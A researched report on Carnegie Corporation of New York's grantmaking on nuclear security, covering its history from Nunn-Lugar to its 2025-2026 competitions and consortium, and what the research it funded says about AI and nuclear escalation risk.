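# Carnegie Corporation of New York: funding for AI, nuclear and emerging-technology security

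## The foundation and its nuclear security program

Carnegie Corporation of New York is a private grantmaking foundation that supports work on education, democracy and peace. Andrew Carnegie, the Scottish-born steelmaker, founded it in 1911 to "promote the advancement and diffusion of knowledge and understanding". It funds universities, think tanks and other nonprofit organizations in the United States and abroad. Since 1983 its grants have included funding for work to reduce the danger of nuclear war. Since 2015 the nuclear grants have also paid for research on how new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), change that danger.

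On 9 June 2026, its 115th anniversary, the foundation began operating as the Andrew Carnegie Foundation. Its communications chief, Ford (2026), wrote in *Carnegie Corporation of New York Changes Its Name* that the old name caused confusion, because the foundation is not a company and gives money far beyond New York. When Carnegie created the foundation in 1911, he had already founded more than 20 institutions and had run out of conventional names. The word "corporation" also sounded less commercial then, according to Ford (2026) in *What Would Andrew Carnegie Think?* The foundation's legal name, mission and grantmaking procedures have not changed.

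Carnegie sold his steel company in 1901 for nearly $500 million, and ten years later he endowed the foundation with $135 million of his remaining fortune. By September 2025 the endowment was $4.8 billion, according to the Andrew Carnegie Foundation's *Information for Media*, and the grantmaking budget for fiscal year 2026 was $221 million. In the ten years to 30 September 2025, the foundation made 3,761 grants totaling $1.6 billion.

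The foundation is easy to confuse with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank that Carnegie founded a year earlier, in 1910, with $10 million. The Carnegie Endowment employs scholars, publishes research and advises governments. Carnegie Corporation funds other organizations to do such work, including the Carnegie Endowment, which received $500,000 in the round that Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026) describes. The two institutions also have separate records in nuclear policy. Rose Gottemoeller ran the Carnegie Endowment's Moscow center from 2006 to 2008 and then became the chief American negotiator of New START, the 2010 arms treaty with Russia. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012), a short history of both institutions, counts the treaty among the think tank's successes,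 not the foundation's.

### Some terms from nuclear policy

The $500,000 grant was for work on "strategic stability", a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. Strategic stability depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If one state could destroy all of a rival's weapons in a single attack, it might be tempted to try in a crisis, and the rival, knowing this, might fire early to avoid losing them. If the rival can hide enough missiles to retaliate after any attack, for example on submarines, the first state gains nothing by attacking and the rival has no need to fire early.

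Anything that exposes the hidden weapons or limits the retaliation weakens this arrangement, even if its builder intends it for defense. Carl Robichaud, who led the foundation's nuclear grantmaking for more than a decade, gave missile defense as an example in the Hear This Idea interview *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*. A state that faces a strong defense may build more missiles to ensure that some get through.

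Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to manage its nuclear weapons and to order or prevent their use. It has to deliver a valid order quickly and stop a mistaken one. Robichaud cites a 1983 incident in which a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and did not report it up the chain of command.

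Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts and former officials of different states. They are usually called Track 1.5 if serving officials also take part. Such talks let participants try out ideas that their governments are not ready to commit to, and keep meeting when official talks have stopped. One of the January 2026 grants gave the National Academy of Sciences $350,000 for Track II dialogues between Americans and Russians, partly to sustain relationships that both countries would need in a crisis.

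### From "Avoiding Nuclear War" to Nunn-Lugar

David Hamburg became president of Carnegie Corporation in 1982, and a year later the foundation launched a program called Avoiding Nuclear War. Tension between the United States and the Soviet Union was high, and the two governments were hardly talking. The foundation also thought that the academic study of international security needed reviving. It paid for research on arms control, for contacts between American and Soviet specialists, and for American institutions that worked on either. Some of the money went to sharing this expertise with politicians. The Aspen Institute, for instance, ran a series of conferences where members of Congress met leading authorities on U.S.-Soviet relations.

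The best-known result came in 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed. *Nunn-Lugar Report*, by the historian Soskis (2013), draws on participants' recollections, foundation reports and later scholarship to reconstruct the story. That August, shortly after a failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, Senator Sam Nunn of Georgia traveled from an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest to Moscow and met Gorbachev. Nunn came home convinced that the United States had to help keep the Soviet arsenal under central control. With Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, he proposed spending defense money on humanitarian aid and on transporting, storing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The White House gave the plan little support, many in Congress saw it as a handout to the Soviet Union, and it failed.

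Carnegie Corporation had meanwhile been funding expert groups on the same problem. The first was the Committee on Reducing the Nuclear Danger, which the foundation had requested. McGeorge Bundy, a former adviser to President Kennedy, chaired it with the physicist Sidney Drell and Admiral William Crowe. Carnegie then supported a Prevention of Proliferation Task Force with grants to the Brookings Institution, and the MacArthur Foundation helped fund it. The task force's report, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, described how revolution, secession or civil chaos could break down the Soviet system for controlling nuclear weapons and let warheads, bomb material or know-how fall into dangerous hands.

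Hamburg arranged for the report's principal author, Ashton Carter of Harvard, to brief Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar. A few days later Carter briefed a larger group of senators, and several who had opposed the earlier plan changed their minds. Carter also worked with Nunn's and Lugar's staff on a bill. President George H. W. Bush signed the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act, usually called Nunn-Lugar, on 12 December 1991, weeks after the first attempt had collapsed.

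The program it created used American defense money to secure and destroy weapons across the former Soviet Union. In 1994 one operation removed 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, enough for 20 to 30 nuclear weapons. By 2009 the program had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles and 32 nuclear submarines, according to figures Soskis collected.

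It is harder to say how much credit the foundation deserves for this. *Nunn-Lugar Award Honors Two Nuclear Security Pioneers* (Ford, 2016) quotes Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, on the report that "gave birth to the Nunn-Lugar idea". His research group was compiling a history of the program with Carnegie Corporation's support. Carter, by 2016 the secretary of defense, thanked the foundation for funding the research, in remarks that the U.S. Department of Defense published. Soskis was more cautious, concluding that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the report, though almost certainly not as fast, and leaving open how far the report shaped the text of the law. Nunn and Lugar were both considering such legislation before they saw the report, and one scholar of the episode thought that visiting Soviet officials did more than anyone to convey the urgency.

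Speed mattered a great deal in late 1991. The foundation seems to have helped by already having specialists at work on the question and then arranging for them to meet the right senators. This is a more modest claim than that the foundation originated the idea, but the evidence for it is good.

### The Carnegie Commission, 1988–1993

Under Hamburg, the foundation also began a broader project in April 1988, the Carnegie Commission on Science, Technology, and Government. Its task was to assess how government at all levels uses scientific and technical knowledge in making policy (Carnegie Commission on Science, Technology, and Government, 1992). The biologist and Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg and William T. Golden, chairman of the American Museum of Natural History, led it. The commission had 22 members, an advisory council and 15 committees and task forces, and its participants included former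 presidents Jimmy Carter and Gerald Ford. *Experts Assess Carnegie Commission's Impact On U.S. Science Policy* (Spector, 1993) puts the cost over five years at $12 million to $15 million, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Science and Politics* puts it at $10.7 million.

The commission concentrated on how the government made decisions, not on what it should do about any particular technology. Lederberg thought a proper process would produce the right answers by itself. Most of the commission's roughly 400 recommendations concerned offices, advisers and committees. For example, it wanted a science counselor to the secretary of state, and it urged the executive branch to consolidate its advice to the president on the environment, energy and the economy. It also proposed a national forum where industry, academia, nonprofits and the public would discuss long-term goals for science and technology.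 Frank Press, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, welcomed the idea of hosting the forum and planned to ask Carnegie Corporation to help set it up, according to The Scientist's *Researchers Applaud Call for a National Science Forum*.

According to Spector, the Bush and Clinton administrations had put several of the commission's recommendations into effect by the time it closed in June 1993. Vice President Al Gore credited it with influencing federal and state governments. Bruce Smith of the Brookings Institution gave the commission high marks overall but complained that it wanted a science adviser for everyone "and his uncle". Representative George Brown admired its work but thought many of the reorganizations it proposed were impractical, and he had tried for some of the same changes without success. Representative Rick Boucher, who chaired a House subcommittee on science,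 wanted more specific advice. The commission was also criticized for its membership, since only three of the 22 members were women and most were over 50. Hamburg said afterwards that a second attempt would include more young scientists, women and minorities.

The foundation's clearest influence on government may have come through people whose work it had supported. William Perry, who chaired the commission's task force on national security, became deputy secretary of defense in 1993 and secretary a year later. Ashton Carter, a member of the same task force, was President Clinton's nominee for assistant secretary of defense and went on to oversee the Nunn-Lugar program. The foundation's grants had helped bring about the program that both men ended up running.

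### The later program and MacArthur's exit

Vartan Gregorian, who succeeded Hamburg in 1997, kept nuclear weapons at the center of the foundation's security work. In a 1999 essay he cited Russia's instability and the emergence of India and Pakistan as nuclear powers, and promised particular attention to the secure storage of weapons and bomb-grade material and to the safety of command-and-control systems. From 2004 the foundation also supported the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that Nunn had founded with the media owner Ted Turner, and had given it $3.5 million by 2012. That year Carnegie Corporation and the Carnegie Endowment created a $50,000 prize, named for Nunn and Lugar, for people and institutions that reduce nuclear danger.

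For most of this period Carnegie Corporation was not the field's biggest donor. The MacArthur Foundation began a nuclear program in 1984 and over four decades made nearly 2,000 grants worth roughly $550 million, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. In 2015 MacArthur made the program a "Big Bet", its term for a time-limited effort with a very ambitious goal, which in this case was to eliminate the world's stockpiles of weapons-usable material.

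Outside evaluators reported in 2020 that the MacArthur Foundation's grantees had done much to reduce nuclear risk. According to MacArthur's *Nuclear Challenges*, the evaluators also saw no path to either of the targets the foundation had set, a strengthened nuclear regime by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. In 2021, MacArthur announced that it would leave the field after a final round of funding of about $30 million over three years.

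*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimates that private philanthropy was spending about $47 million a year on nuclear issues, of which MacArthur had supplied about $15 million, or roughly a third. Some put the share higher, including the host of Robichaud's interview, who said about half. Toma's estimate is better supported because it draws on a database of grants and agrees with MacArthur's own figure of $100 million for 2015 to 2020. Toma expected MacArthur's withdrawal to leave an eventual gap of only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, a newer funder that had hired Robichaud away from Carnegie Corporation, planned to give around $10 million.

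The sum understates the loss, since MacArthur's grants were often large, flexible and multiyear. When the program ended in 2024, MacArthur's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) looked at ten core organizations that had received such support during the last round. Nearly half had found some replacement money, but most doubted that they could continue as before. MacArthur has since announced a new Peace Program, but the introduction by the foundation's president, Palfrey, in *Reimagining Peace* does not mention a return to nuclear grantmaking.

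The same evaluation described MacArthur as the largest foundation remaining in the field. MacArthur's departure moved Carnegie Corporation into first place, and Carnegie now calls itself the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security. This can only refer to current giving, since MacArthur's total since the 1980s is about three times Carnegie's.

Carnegie Corporation has published two recent totals for its nuclear grants since 1983. In October 2025 it reported over 600 grants worth more than $160 million. In January 2026 it reported over 620 grants worth approximately $180 million, an average of about $290,000 a grant and a little over $4 million a year. Much of the apparent $20 million increase probably comes from loose rounding or a change in what the foundation counts, rather than new spending, because the January round consisted of twenty grants worth $8.2 million.

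### Leadership and the 2025 strategy

Louise Richardson, formerly vice-chancellor of the University of Oxford, is the foundation's thirteenth president and the first woman in the post. The International Program, which covers peace, security and African higher education, makes the foundation's nuclear grants. Jonathan Tepperman, a former editor-in-chief of *Foreign Policy*, took charge of the program on 13 May 2026 and can award more than $70 million a year, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Jonathan Tepperman Named Vice President, International Program* (2026). That is nearly a third of the foundation's grantmaking budget. His predecessor, Stephen Del Rosso, had left in March after 27 years at the foundation. James McKeon, a program officer in the division, spoke for the foundation on the January 2026 nuclear grants.

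Tepperman inherited a strategy that Del Rosso had introduced in October 2025. It has three themes, which Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) set out as follows:

- Preventing and managing conflict: work that helps to settle conflicts already under way or just emerging, with "regional flashpoints, new technologies, and strategic threats" singled out for attention.
- Movements of people: the security, political, economic and social effects of migration and displacement.
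- Non-state actors: how armed groups, companies, civil society and social movements affect conflict and government.

None of the three themes mentions nuclear weapons by name. They fit best under the first, which refers to new technologies and strategic threats, and the January 2026 announcement includes nuclear security in a program made up of these three areas. The announcement of Tepperman's appointment three months later instead lists two "longstanding areas of support" alongside the three themes: nuclear risk, and higher education and research in Africa. Under either description the nuclear work continues, but it is no longer a headline subject as it was under Hamburg and Gregorian.

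The first open competition under the strategy covered only migration and non-state actors. It drew more than 400 submissions, and in July 2026 the foundation awarded $19.4 million to twelve organizations (Crooks, 2026, *More than $19 Million in Grants from the Andrew Carnegie Foundation*). The Migration Policy Institute received $2 million to study whether wider legal migration routes weaken traffickers and armed groups. Cornell University received $1.5 million to track how armed groups in Africa acquire drones.

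| | Nuclear security, January 2026 | Migration and non-state actors, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | $8.2 million | $19.4 million |
| Recipients | 20 | 12 |
| Size of each grant | $300,000 to $800,000 | about $1 million to $2 million |
| Average grant | about $410,000 | about $1.6 million |

The average grant in July was about four times the size of the average in January. Inter Mediate, a London group that works on negotiations, received $400,000 in one round to strengthen crisis channels between nuclear rivals and $1.5 million in the other for work on conflicts that drive people from their homes. Nuclear security was the smaller of the two commitments that the foundation, the field's largest private donor, announced in the first seven months of 2026. The two rounds don't cover a full year, and eight of the January grants came from a separate competition that the foundation runs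 with other nuclear funders.

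## How grants on technology and nuclear risk are awarded

Carnegie Corporation funds nuclear work in two main ways. It renews grants to organizations it already knows, often as core support, which pays for an organization's general work rather than one project. One example is the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that publishes research on nuclear policy. Its entry in the foundation's grants database lists at least one grant every second year from 2009 to 2025. The foundation also issues requests for proposals, open competitions in which it names a theme and invites applications.

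Much of the foundation's research on new technology and nuclear risk has come from such competitions. It held three on that theme, in 2015, 2017 and 2025. A fourth, run with other funders, covered nuclear dangers more broadly, and its winners were made public in January 2026.

### The 2025 competition, from call to grant

On 22 January 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York published its *Call for Proposals* for projects on how new technologies affect nuclear risk, with particular interest in outer space, AI, cyberspace and quantum technology. Each project could receive up to $500,000 and run for up to two years. The foundation expected to make five to seven grants worth up to $2.5 million in total. Think tanks, university centers and independent nongovernmental organizations could apply if they were based in the United States, and the foundation encouraged them to find foreign partners.

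Applicants had just over five weeks to send a concept note of at most 1,000 words, with a page of short biographies. In the note, they had to identify a gap in knowledge, explain how they would fill it, name their audience and the biggest obstacles they expected, and say how much money they wanted and who else was funding the work. The foundation encouraged teams that combined technical and policy expertise and were led by people early or midway through their careers.

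By 15 May the foundation was to invite the finalists to write full proposals. It did not mention outside reviewers in this call, though it had used them in both earlier competitions. The last step was a vote by the board of trustees on 11 September. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced the seven winners on 14 October, almost nine months after the call.

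The grants came to $3.21 million, about $700,000 above the ceiling in the call. The foundation had also said it would prefer organizations it was not already funding, but at least two of the seven recipients, the Arms Control Association and the Federation of American Scientists, were current grantees. The federation, a research group known for its estimates of nuclear arsenals, was partway through a three-year grant, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Federation of American Scientists*.

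The Arms Control Association won $500,000 for the only project in the round whose published purpose mentions AI. In the foundation's view, existing research had described how AI in nuclear operations might destabilize a crisis but had made only vague recommendations. The association is to bring AI and nuclear specialists together for roundtables and simulations and produce specific safety measures. When the grant was announced, its partners were the London think tank European Leadership Network and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. The network's web page for the project, *Firebreaks*, lists the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab in place of the center.

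### The competitions of 2015 and 2017

The first competition drew nearly 50 applications from universities and think tanks in the United States and Europe. Staff and a panel of outside jurors reviewed them (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Technologies and the Nuclear Threat*, 2015). The six winning teams all planned to involve policymakers from the start and to work from open sources. Carl Robichaud, who ran the competition, valued unclassified research because anyone could challenge the results, even without a security clearance (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Six Nuclear Security Programs Win Major Grants*, 2015).

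The second competition opened in December 2016 with Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2016). Applicants sent a letter of inquiry by 1 February 2017, a jury scored the letters, and the foundation invited the best applicants to submit full proposals. It warned that they would have to write these quickly, because requests had to reach the trustees well before the board met. Approved grants were to start on 1 October. Applicants had to show how they would go beyond publishing a report or book to reach officials, military planners or the public, for instance through briefings or unofficial dialogues.

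Eight of 50 proposals won grants, and more than a dozen experts from government, industry and academia served on the review panel (Ford, *Eight Grants to Address Emerging Threats in Nuclear Security*, 2019). Ford's article is dated December 2019, but the competition took place in 2017. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, one of the winners, announced its award on 17 October 2017 (*Carnegie Endowment Wins Grant for Work to Reduce Cyber Threats*). Carnegie Corporation of New York's database entries for two other winners, *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI)* and *Australian National University*, are dated 7 September 2017.

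### The consortium

By 2025 the MacArthur Foundation had left the nuclear field, and Carnegie Corporation was looking for other donors to share the work. In April of that year, Louise Richardson announced a consortium of private funders at the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy conference. The members pledged up to $10.2 million over two years, including up to $4 million from Carnegie Corporation, according to the Corporation's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025).

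The other founding members were an anonymous donor and three organizations:

- Longview Philanthropy has a fund for nuclear weapons policy. Robichaud directs its nuclear work, so the person who ran Carnegie Corporation's first two technology competitions is now one of its partners.
- Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, takes part through a fund for global catastrophic risks.
- PAX sapiens runs the Open Nuclear Network, which studies nuclear risk from open sources.

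Carnegie Corporation coordinates the consortium, but members do not pool their money, and each reviews the applications and makes its own decisions. To encourage cooperation, the consortium offers matching support for proposals that more than one member backs, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*. A winner may therefore have several grant agreements for one project, with different terms. In the first round, Carnegie Corporation let grantees spend up to 15% on indirect costs, such as administration, while Longview's usual limit was 10%.

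Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025), which opened the consortium's first round that June, was much less restrictive than the foundation's own call in January. Organizations in any country could apply, and so could individuals. Applicants could request $50,000 to $750,000 for work in any of five areas, the first of which was emerging technologies, with AI as the leading example. All the members were to assess each concept note, and outside experts would then review expanded proposals from the applicants who passed that stage. The consortium planned to decide by the end of September but announced the results on 29 January 2026.

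The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers received nearly 500 applications in its first round and funded twelve. The grants totaled $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Consortium members had found many more proposals worth considering, and Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* put their combined cost at over $68 million. Only three of the twelve projects received at least $500,000, the likely minimum reported earlier in Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*.

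Carnegie Corporation put $2.99 million, 55% of the total, into eight of the projects. Longview backed ten, PAX sapiens five and Founders Pledge one. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder concerned with global catastrophic risks, joined the consortium when the results came out.

The second call followed on 2 April 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) set out two sizes of grant: $50,000 to $200,000 for up to two years, meant partly for testing new ideas, and $200,000 to $1 million for up to three years. It reduced the five areas to three:

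- Escalation and instability in a crisis, including the vulnerability of command and control.
- Verification, monitoring and other ways of making nuclear developments easier to see.
- Governance, institutions and the training of experts.

Emerging technology no longer has its own area. AI comes under the first area, along with space and cyber, as a field where events could become entangled with nuclear weapons. The consortium also asked for more evidence of practical effect. Applicants had to name the people they meant to influence and explain what those people would do differently. The members said they would not usually favor general awareness campaigns, or academic publishing with no plan for getting the results used.

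Applications closed on 29 May, and the consortium expected to announce its decisions in late fall or winter 2026. It does not appear to have done so by early December. If Carnegie Corporation keeps to its original pledge, it has about $1 million left for this round.

### Who received the money

Carnegie Corporation has spent about $3 million, not adjusted for inflation, on each of the four competitions. Its *Annual Report 2015* (2015) gives exact amounts for two of the first six winners, and Georgia Tech's *Carnegie Corp. Awards $485,000 Grant to Nunn School to Study Nuclear Instability* (2015) gives the amount for a third. The amounts for the consortium round include only Carnegie Corporation's share.

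| Round | Grantee | Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Carnegie Endowment | Non-nuclear weapons that could lead to nuclear escalation | $500,000 |
| 2015 | Center for a New American Security, with Harvard | Disruptive technologies and U.S.-Russian stability | $500,000 |
| 2015 | Georgetown University | Disruptive technologies and deterrence | up to $500,000 |
| 2015 | Georgia Tech | Command and control in cyber conflict | $485,000 |
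| 2015 | King's College London | Missile defense and deterrence | up to $500,000 |
| 2015 | RAND Corporation | Limiting the spread of hypersonic missiles | up to $500,000 |
| 2017 | Australian National University | AI, sensors and data processing in anti-submarine warfare | $450,000 |
| 2017 | Atlantic Council | Computer, space and missile defense technology and the balance of power | $250,000 |
| 2017 | Carnegie Endowment | Cyber threats to U.S. and Chinese nuclear command and control | $450,000 |
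| 2017 | Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments | Hypersonic technology and nuclear stability | $250,000 |
| 2017 | Center for Strategic and International Studies | Sensors, networks and what leaders know in a crisis | $402,000 |
| 2017 | Royal United Services Institute, with the Center for Nonproliferation Studies | Precision strikes by non-nuclear states | $430,000 |
| 2017 | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | Machine learning and autonomy in nuclear operations | $400,000 |
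| 2017 | University of California, Berkeley, with two national laboratories | Games about low-yield, high-precision nuclear weapons | $500,000 |
| 2025 | Arms Control Association, with partners | Safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations | $500,000 |
| 2025 | Federation of American Scientists, with the British American Security Information Council | Effects of new technologies on mobile launchers on land and at sea | $500,000 |
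| 2025 | Foreign Policy Research Institute | Space security plan with commercial companies | $320,000 |
| 2025 | Princeton University | Key new technologies and nuclear stability | $500,000 |
| 2025 | RAND Corporation, with the Atlantic Council | New technologies as an alternative to a much larger arsenal | $500,000 |
| 2025 | Rhode Island School of Design | New technologies and decisions in a nuclear crisis | $500,000 |
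| 2025 | University of Texas at Austin, with the Nuclear Threat Initiative | Effects of nuclear explosions in space | $390,000 |
| Consortium | Atlantic Council | Wargames about limited nuclear strikes | $385,000 |
| Consortium | Council on Strategic Risks | Dialogues on keeping nuclear weapons out of space | $350,000 |
| Consortium | Inter Mediate | Crisis channels between nuclear rivals | $400,000 |
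| Consortium | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Verifying whether there are warheads in orbit | $400,000 |
| Consortium | New America | Stopping escalation after a first nuclear use | $400,000 |
| Consortium | Search for Common Ground | AI simulations of escalation and de-escalation | $450,000 |
| Consortium | University of Wisconsin–Madison | Model of the consequences of nuclear conflict | $300,000 |
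| Consortium | Verification Research, Training and Information Centre | Estimate of China's fissile stocks and weapons potential | $300,000 |

### How much of it concerns AI

One way to measure the foundation's interest in AI is to add up the grants whose published purpose names AI or machine learning.

| | 2015 | 2017 | 2025 | Consortium, January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | nearly 50 | 50 | not announced | nearly 500 |
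| Carnegie Corporation grants | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | about $3 million | $3.13 million | $3.21 million | $2.99 million |
| Purpose names AI | none | $850,000 | $500,000 | $450,000 |
| Share | 0% | 27% | 16% | 15% |

By this count, AI has never received much more than a quarter of the money. The decline since 2017 probably means little, because each percentage depends on one or two grants, and one more would raise it by about 15 points.

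The count can miss a good deal of AI work. Four other winners in 2025 received a total of $2 million to study "emerging and disruptive technologies" in general. AI's share that year would be 16% if they spent none of this money on AI and 78% if they spent all of it. The true share is very likely above 16%. In Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025), a set of interviews with the winners, RAND's Kingston Reif discussed AI systems that could find hidden nuclear forces. The Rhode Island School of Design's answer, written with the AI specialist Alice Saltini, was about policymakers' misunderstanding of advanced AI models.

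For the consortium round, by contrast, the count is too high because it includes a grant that uses AI as a research tool rather than studying it as a danger. Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding organization, will use AI agents to simulate how a crisis might escalate and to test ways of calming it. None of Carnegie Corporation's eight awards in the round explicitly addresses AI as a source of nuclear risk.

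In 2015 the foundation said that, for the time being, it would support research on new technologies and nuclear risk only through the competition, but by 2024 it was also making grants on AI outside it. In June 2024 it gave the Federation of American Scientists a grant to study nuclear command and control systems and the role of AI in them. In September it gave the Stockholm institute a grant on how AI in conventional forces could create pressure to use nuclear weapons. The January 2026 announcement included $400,000 for the AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator, a training program. Together with the Search for Common Ground grant, this brings funding for projects explicitly involving AI to $850,000, or about 10% of the $8.2 million announced that day.

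### Stated reasons for concern about AI

In 2015 the foundation's list of destabilizing technologies began with cyber, precision, hypersonic and space weapons. The foundation placed autonomous weapons with advanced AI on "a longer time horizon". It was most concerned that several technologies might interact in unforeseen ways. "No one knows which capabilities will emerge as risk multipliers," said Robichaud, who wanted to look for problems before they became crises.

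By the December 2016 call, AI appeared in the opening sentence. The foundation now worried that war was getting faster and that AI and similar technologies would be hard to control, because they have both civilian and military uses and governments control only part of their development. Announcing the winners, Robichaud listed machine learning among the developments that had already "compressed decision-making time". A leader with less time is less likely to discover that a warning is false, which was the danger in the 1983 Petrov incident.

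Richardson gave broader reasons when she launched the consortium in 2025, citing nuclear proliferation, regional tensions and geopolitical change without singling out AI. She mentioned emerging technology when describing the donors she hoped to attract, who included people working on existential threats and the risks of new technologies. This seems to have been partly a way to interest a newer group of philanthropists in the long-standing problem of nuclear risk.

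In October 2025, James McKeon raised a much more specific concern, about AI in nuclear command and control. General Anthony Cotton, the head of U.S. Strategic Command, had told the Senate that his command was building AI into these systems to "accelerate human decision-making". McKeon replied that "we don't know how incorporating AI systems is going to complicate things", and that much of the information about this work was inaccessible. Cotton presented speed as a benefit, whereas Robichaud had treated it as a danger. Both can be right, because software that sorts warning data faster could give a commander more time to think, unless everyone then expects a faster answer.

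Over ten years the foundation's concern shifted from weapons that might exist one day to systems that the American military was already installing. Its main reason for funding research, that nobody can say with confidence what the technology will do, has changed less. McKeon returned to general terms in January 2026, saying that emerging technologies, space systems and the speed of modern crises were "creating new pathways to escalation" while arms control weakened.

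The foundation has also supported people who doubt how much new technology matters. In 2016 it invited proposals arguing that the threat was inflated. Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser of Princeton, who won $500,000 in 2025, see little evidence that any nuclear-armed state has significantly changed its strategy because of the past decade's inventions. McKeon said it was "a good thing" that the grantees disagreed.

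## What the funded research says about AI and nuclear war

Most of the AI research that Carnegie Corporation has funded is about people making worse decisions in a crisis because of AI systems, and little of it is about a computer deciding to launch nuclear weapons. The most detailed studies come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), is mainly about AI in nuclear forces. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer (2025), is about AI in other military systems. Together they describe three dangers: AI could leave leaders less time to decide, give them advice they cannot check, or threaten the weapons that a state relies on to retaliate.

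### How a crisis could escalate

A participant in one of SIPRI's workshops devised a scenario in which underwater sensors near Murmansk, a major Russian naval base, pick up an unknown object. It could be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo, so Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert. American early-warning systems detect the change, and the United States raises its own alert level. The object is actually a surveillance drone belonging to a non-nuclear ally of the United States, which has lost control of it and has not told Washington. Boulanin and colleagues call this a remote possibility, but all three dangers can arise in it.

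Armed forces adopt AI to gather information and respond faster. Their opponents then have less time to react, so they automate more of their own warning and command systems, which can leave people on both sides with less time than before. The danger is greatest for Russia and the United States, which keep some nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes. China and India typically store warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime and have promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so a mistaken launch would take longer. A phone call from the ally could end the crisis near Murmansk, but each rise in alert leaves less time for that call.

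Decision-support software combines data from sensors, databases and public sources to describe a situation, predict what will happen next or recommend a response. Suppose the Russian navy uses such a program, and it labels the object a probable torpedo. The officers cannot see how it reached this conclusion and may not have time to find out. Chernavskikh and Palayer think such software can work well when it relies on physics, for example to predict where a missile will land. It is much worse at inferring intentions, and the officers most need to know whether anyone sent the object on purpose.

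People often accept a machine's output without checking it, a tendency called automation bias. The political scientist Michael Horowitz discusses the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Operators can also trust a system too little, as Boulanin and colleagues illustrate with the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

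The missile submarines that Russia bases near Murmansk are part of its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If Russia believed that swarms of autonomous drones could follow these submarines to sea, it might feel pressure to use its weapons before losing them. The country with the drones might also grow bolder.

Hunting down nuclear-armed submarines and mobile missile launchers would be very hard. Water muffles and distorts the signals that sensors need, and naval specialists are extremely skeptical that drones could make the open ocean transparent. Drones could more plausibly watch the narrow passages that submarines use, which would mostly worry countries with few nuclear-armed submarines, such as China, France, India and the United Kingdom. On land, an attacker would have to track every mobile launcher at once, pass on the locations and strike before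 the launchers moved. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large, varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

A state can act on a perceived threat even if it is mistaken. AI is software, so rivals cannot count it as they count missiles, and they may assume the worst.

Ukraine has already used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, according to Chernavskikh and Palayer. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 includes drones among the air attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons, but it has not responded to these strikes with nuclear weapons. The strikes are good evidence that cheap conventional weapons can reach nuclear forces, but weaker evidence that such attacks lead to nuclear war.

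### Uses that could reduce the risk

The same technology might make nuclear war less likely. Boulanin and colleagues name five ways in which it could help:

- Faster and more reliable early warning, which would give leaders a better picture of events.
- Protection of nuclear weapons and command systems against attack, and maintenance that finds faults before they cause accidents.
- Delivery systems that are harder to destroy, such as unmanned submarines.
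- Simulations in which leaders can practice for a crisis.
- Monitoring of arms control agreements, for example by searching satellite images.

Horowitz also thinks that faster warning could relieve some of the time pressure that other uses of AI create.

Some of these benefits come with dangers. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone under development, might be hard to destroy, but it would have no crew to notice an error or refuse an order. Machine learning systems used for monitoring, which find patterns in examples instead of following fixed rules, need a lot of good data, and nobody is sure what a suitable dataset for nuclear disarmament would contain. Governments may also hesitate to accuse a rival of cheating based on a result that no one can explain.

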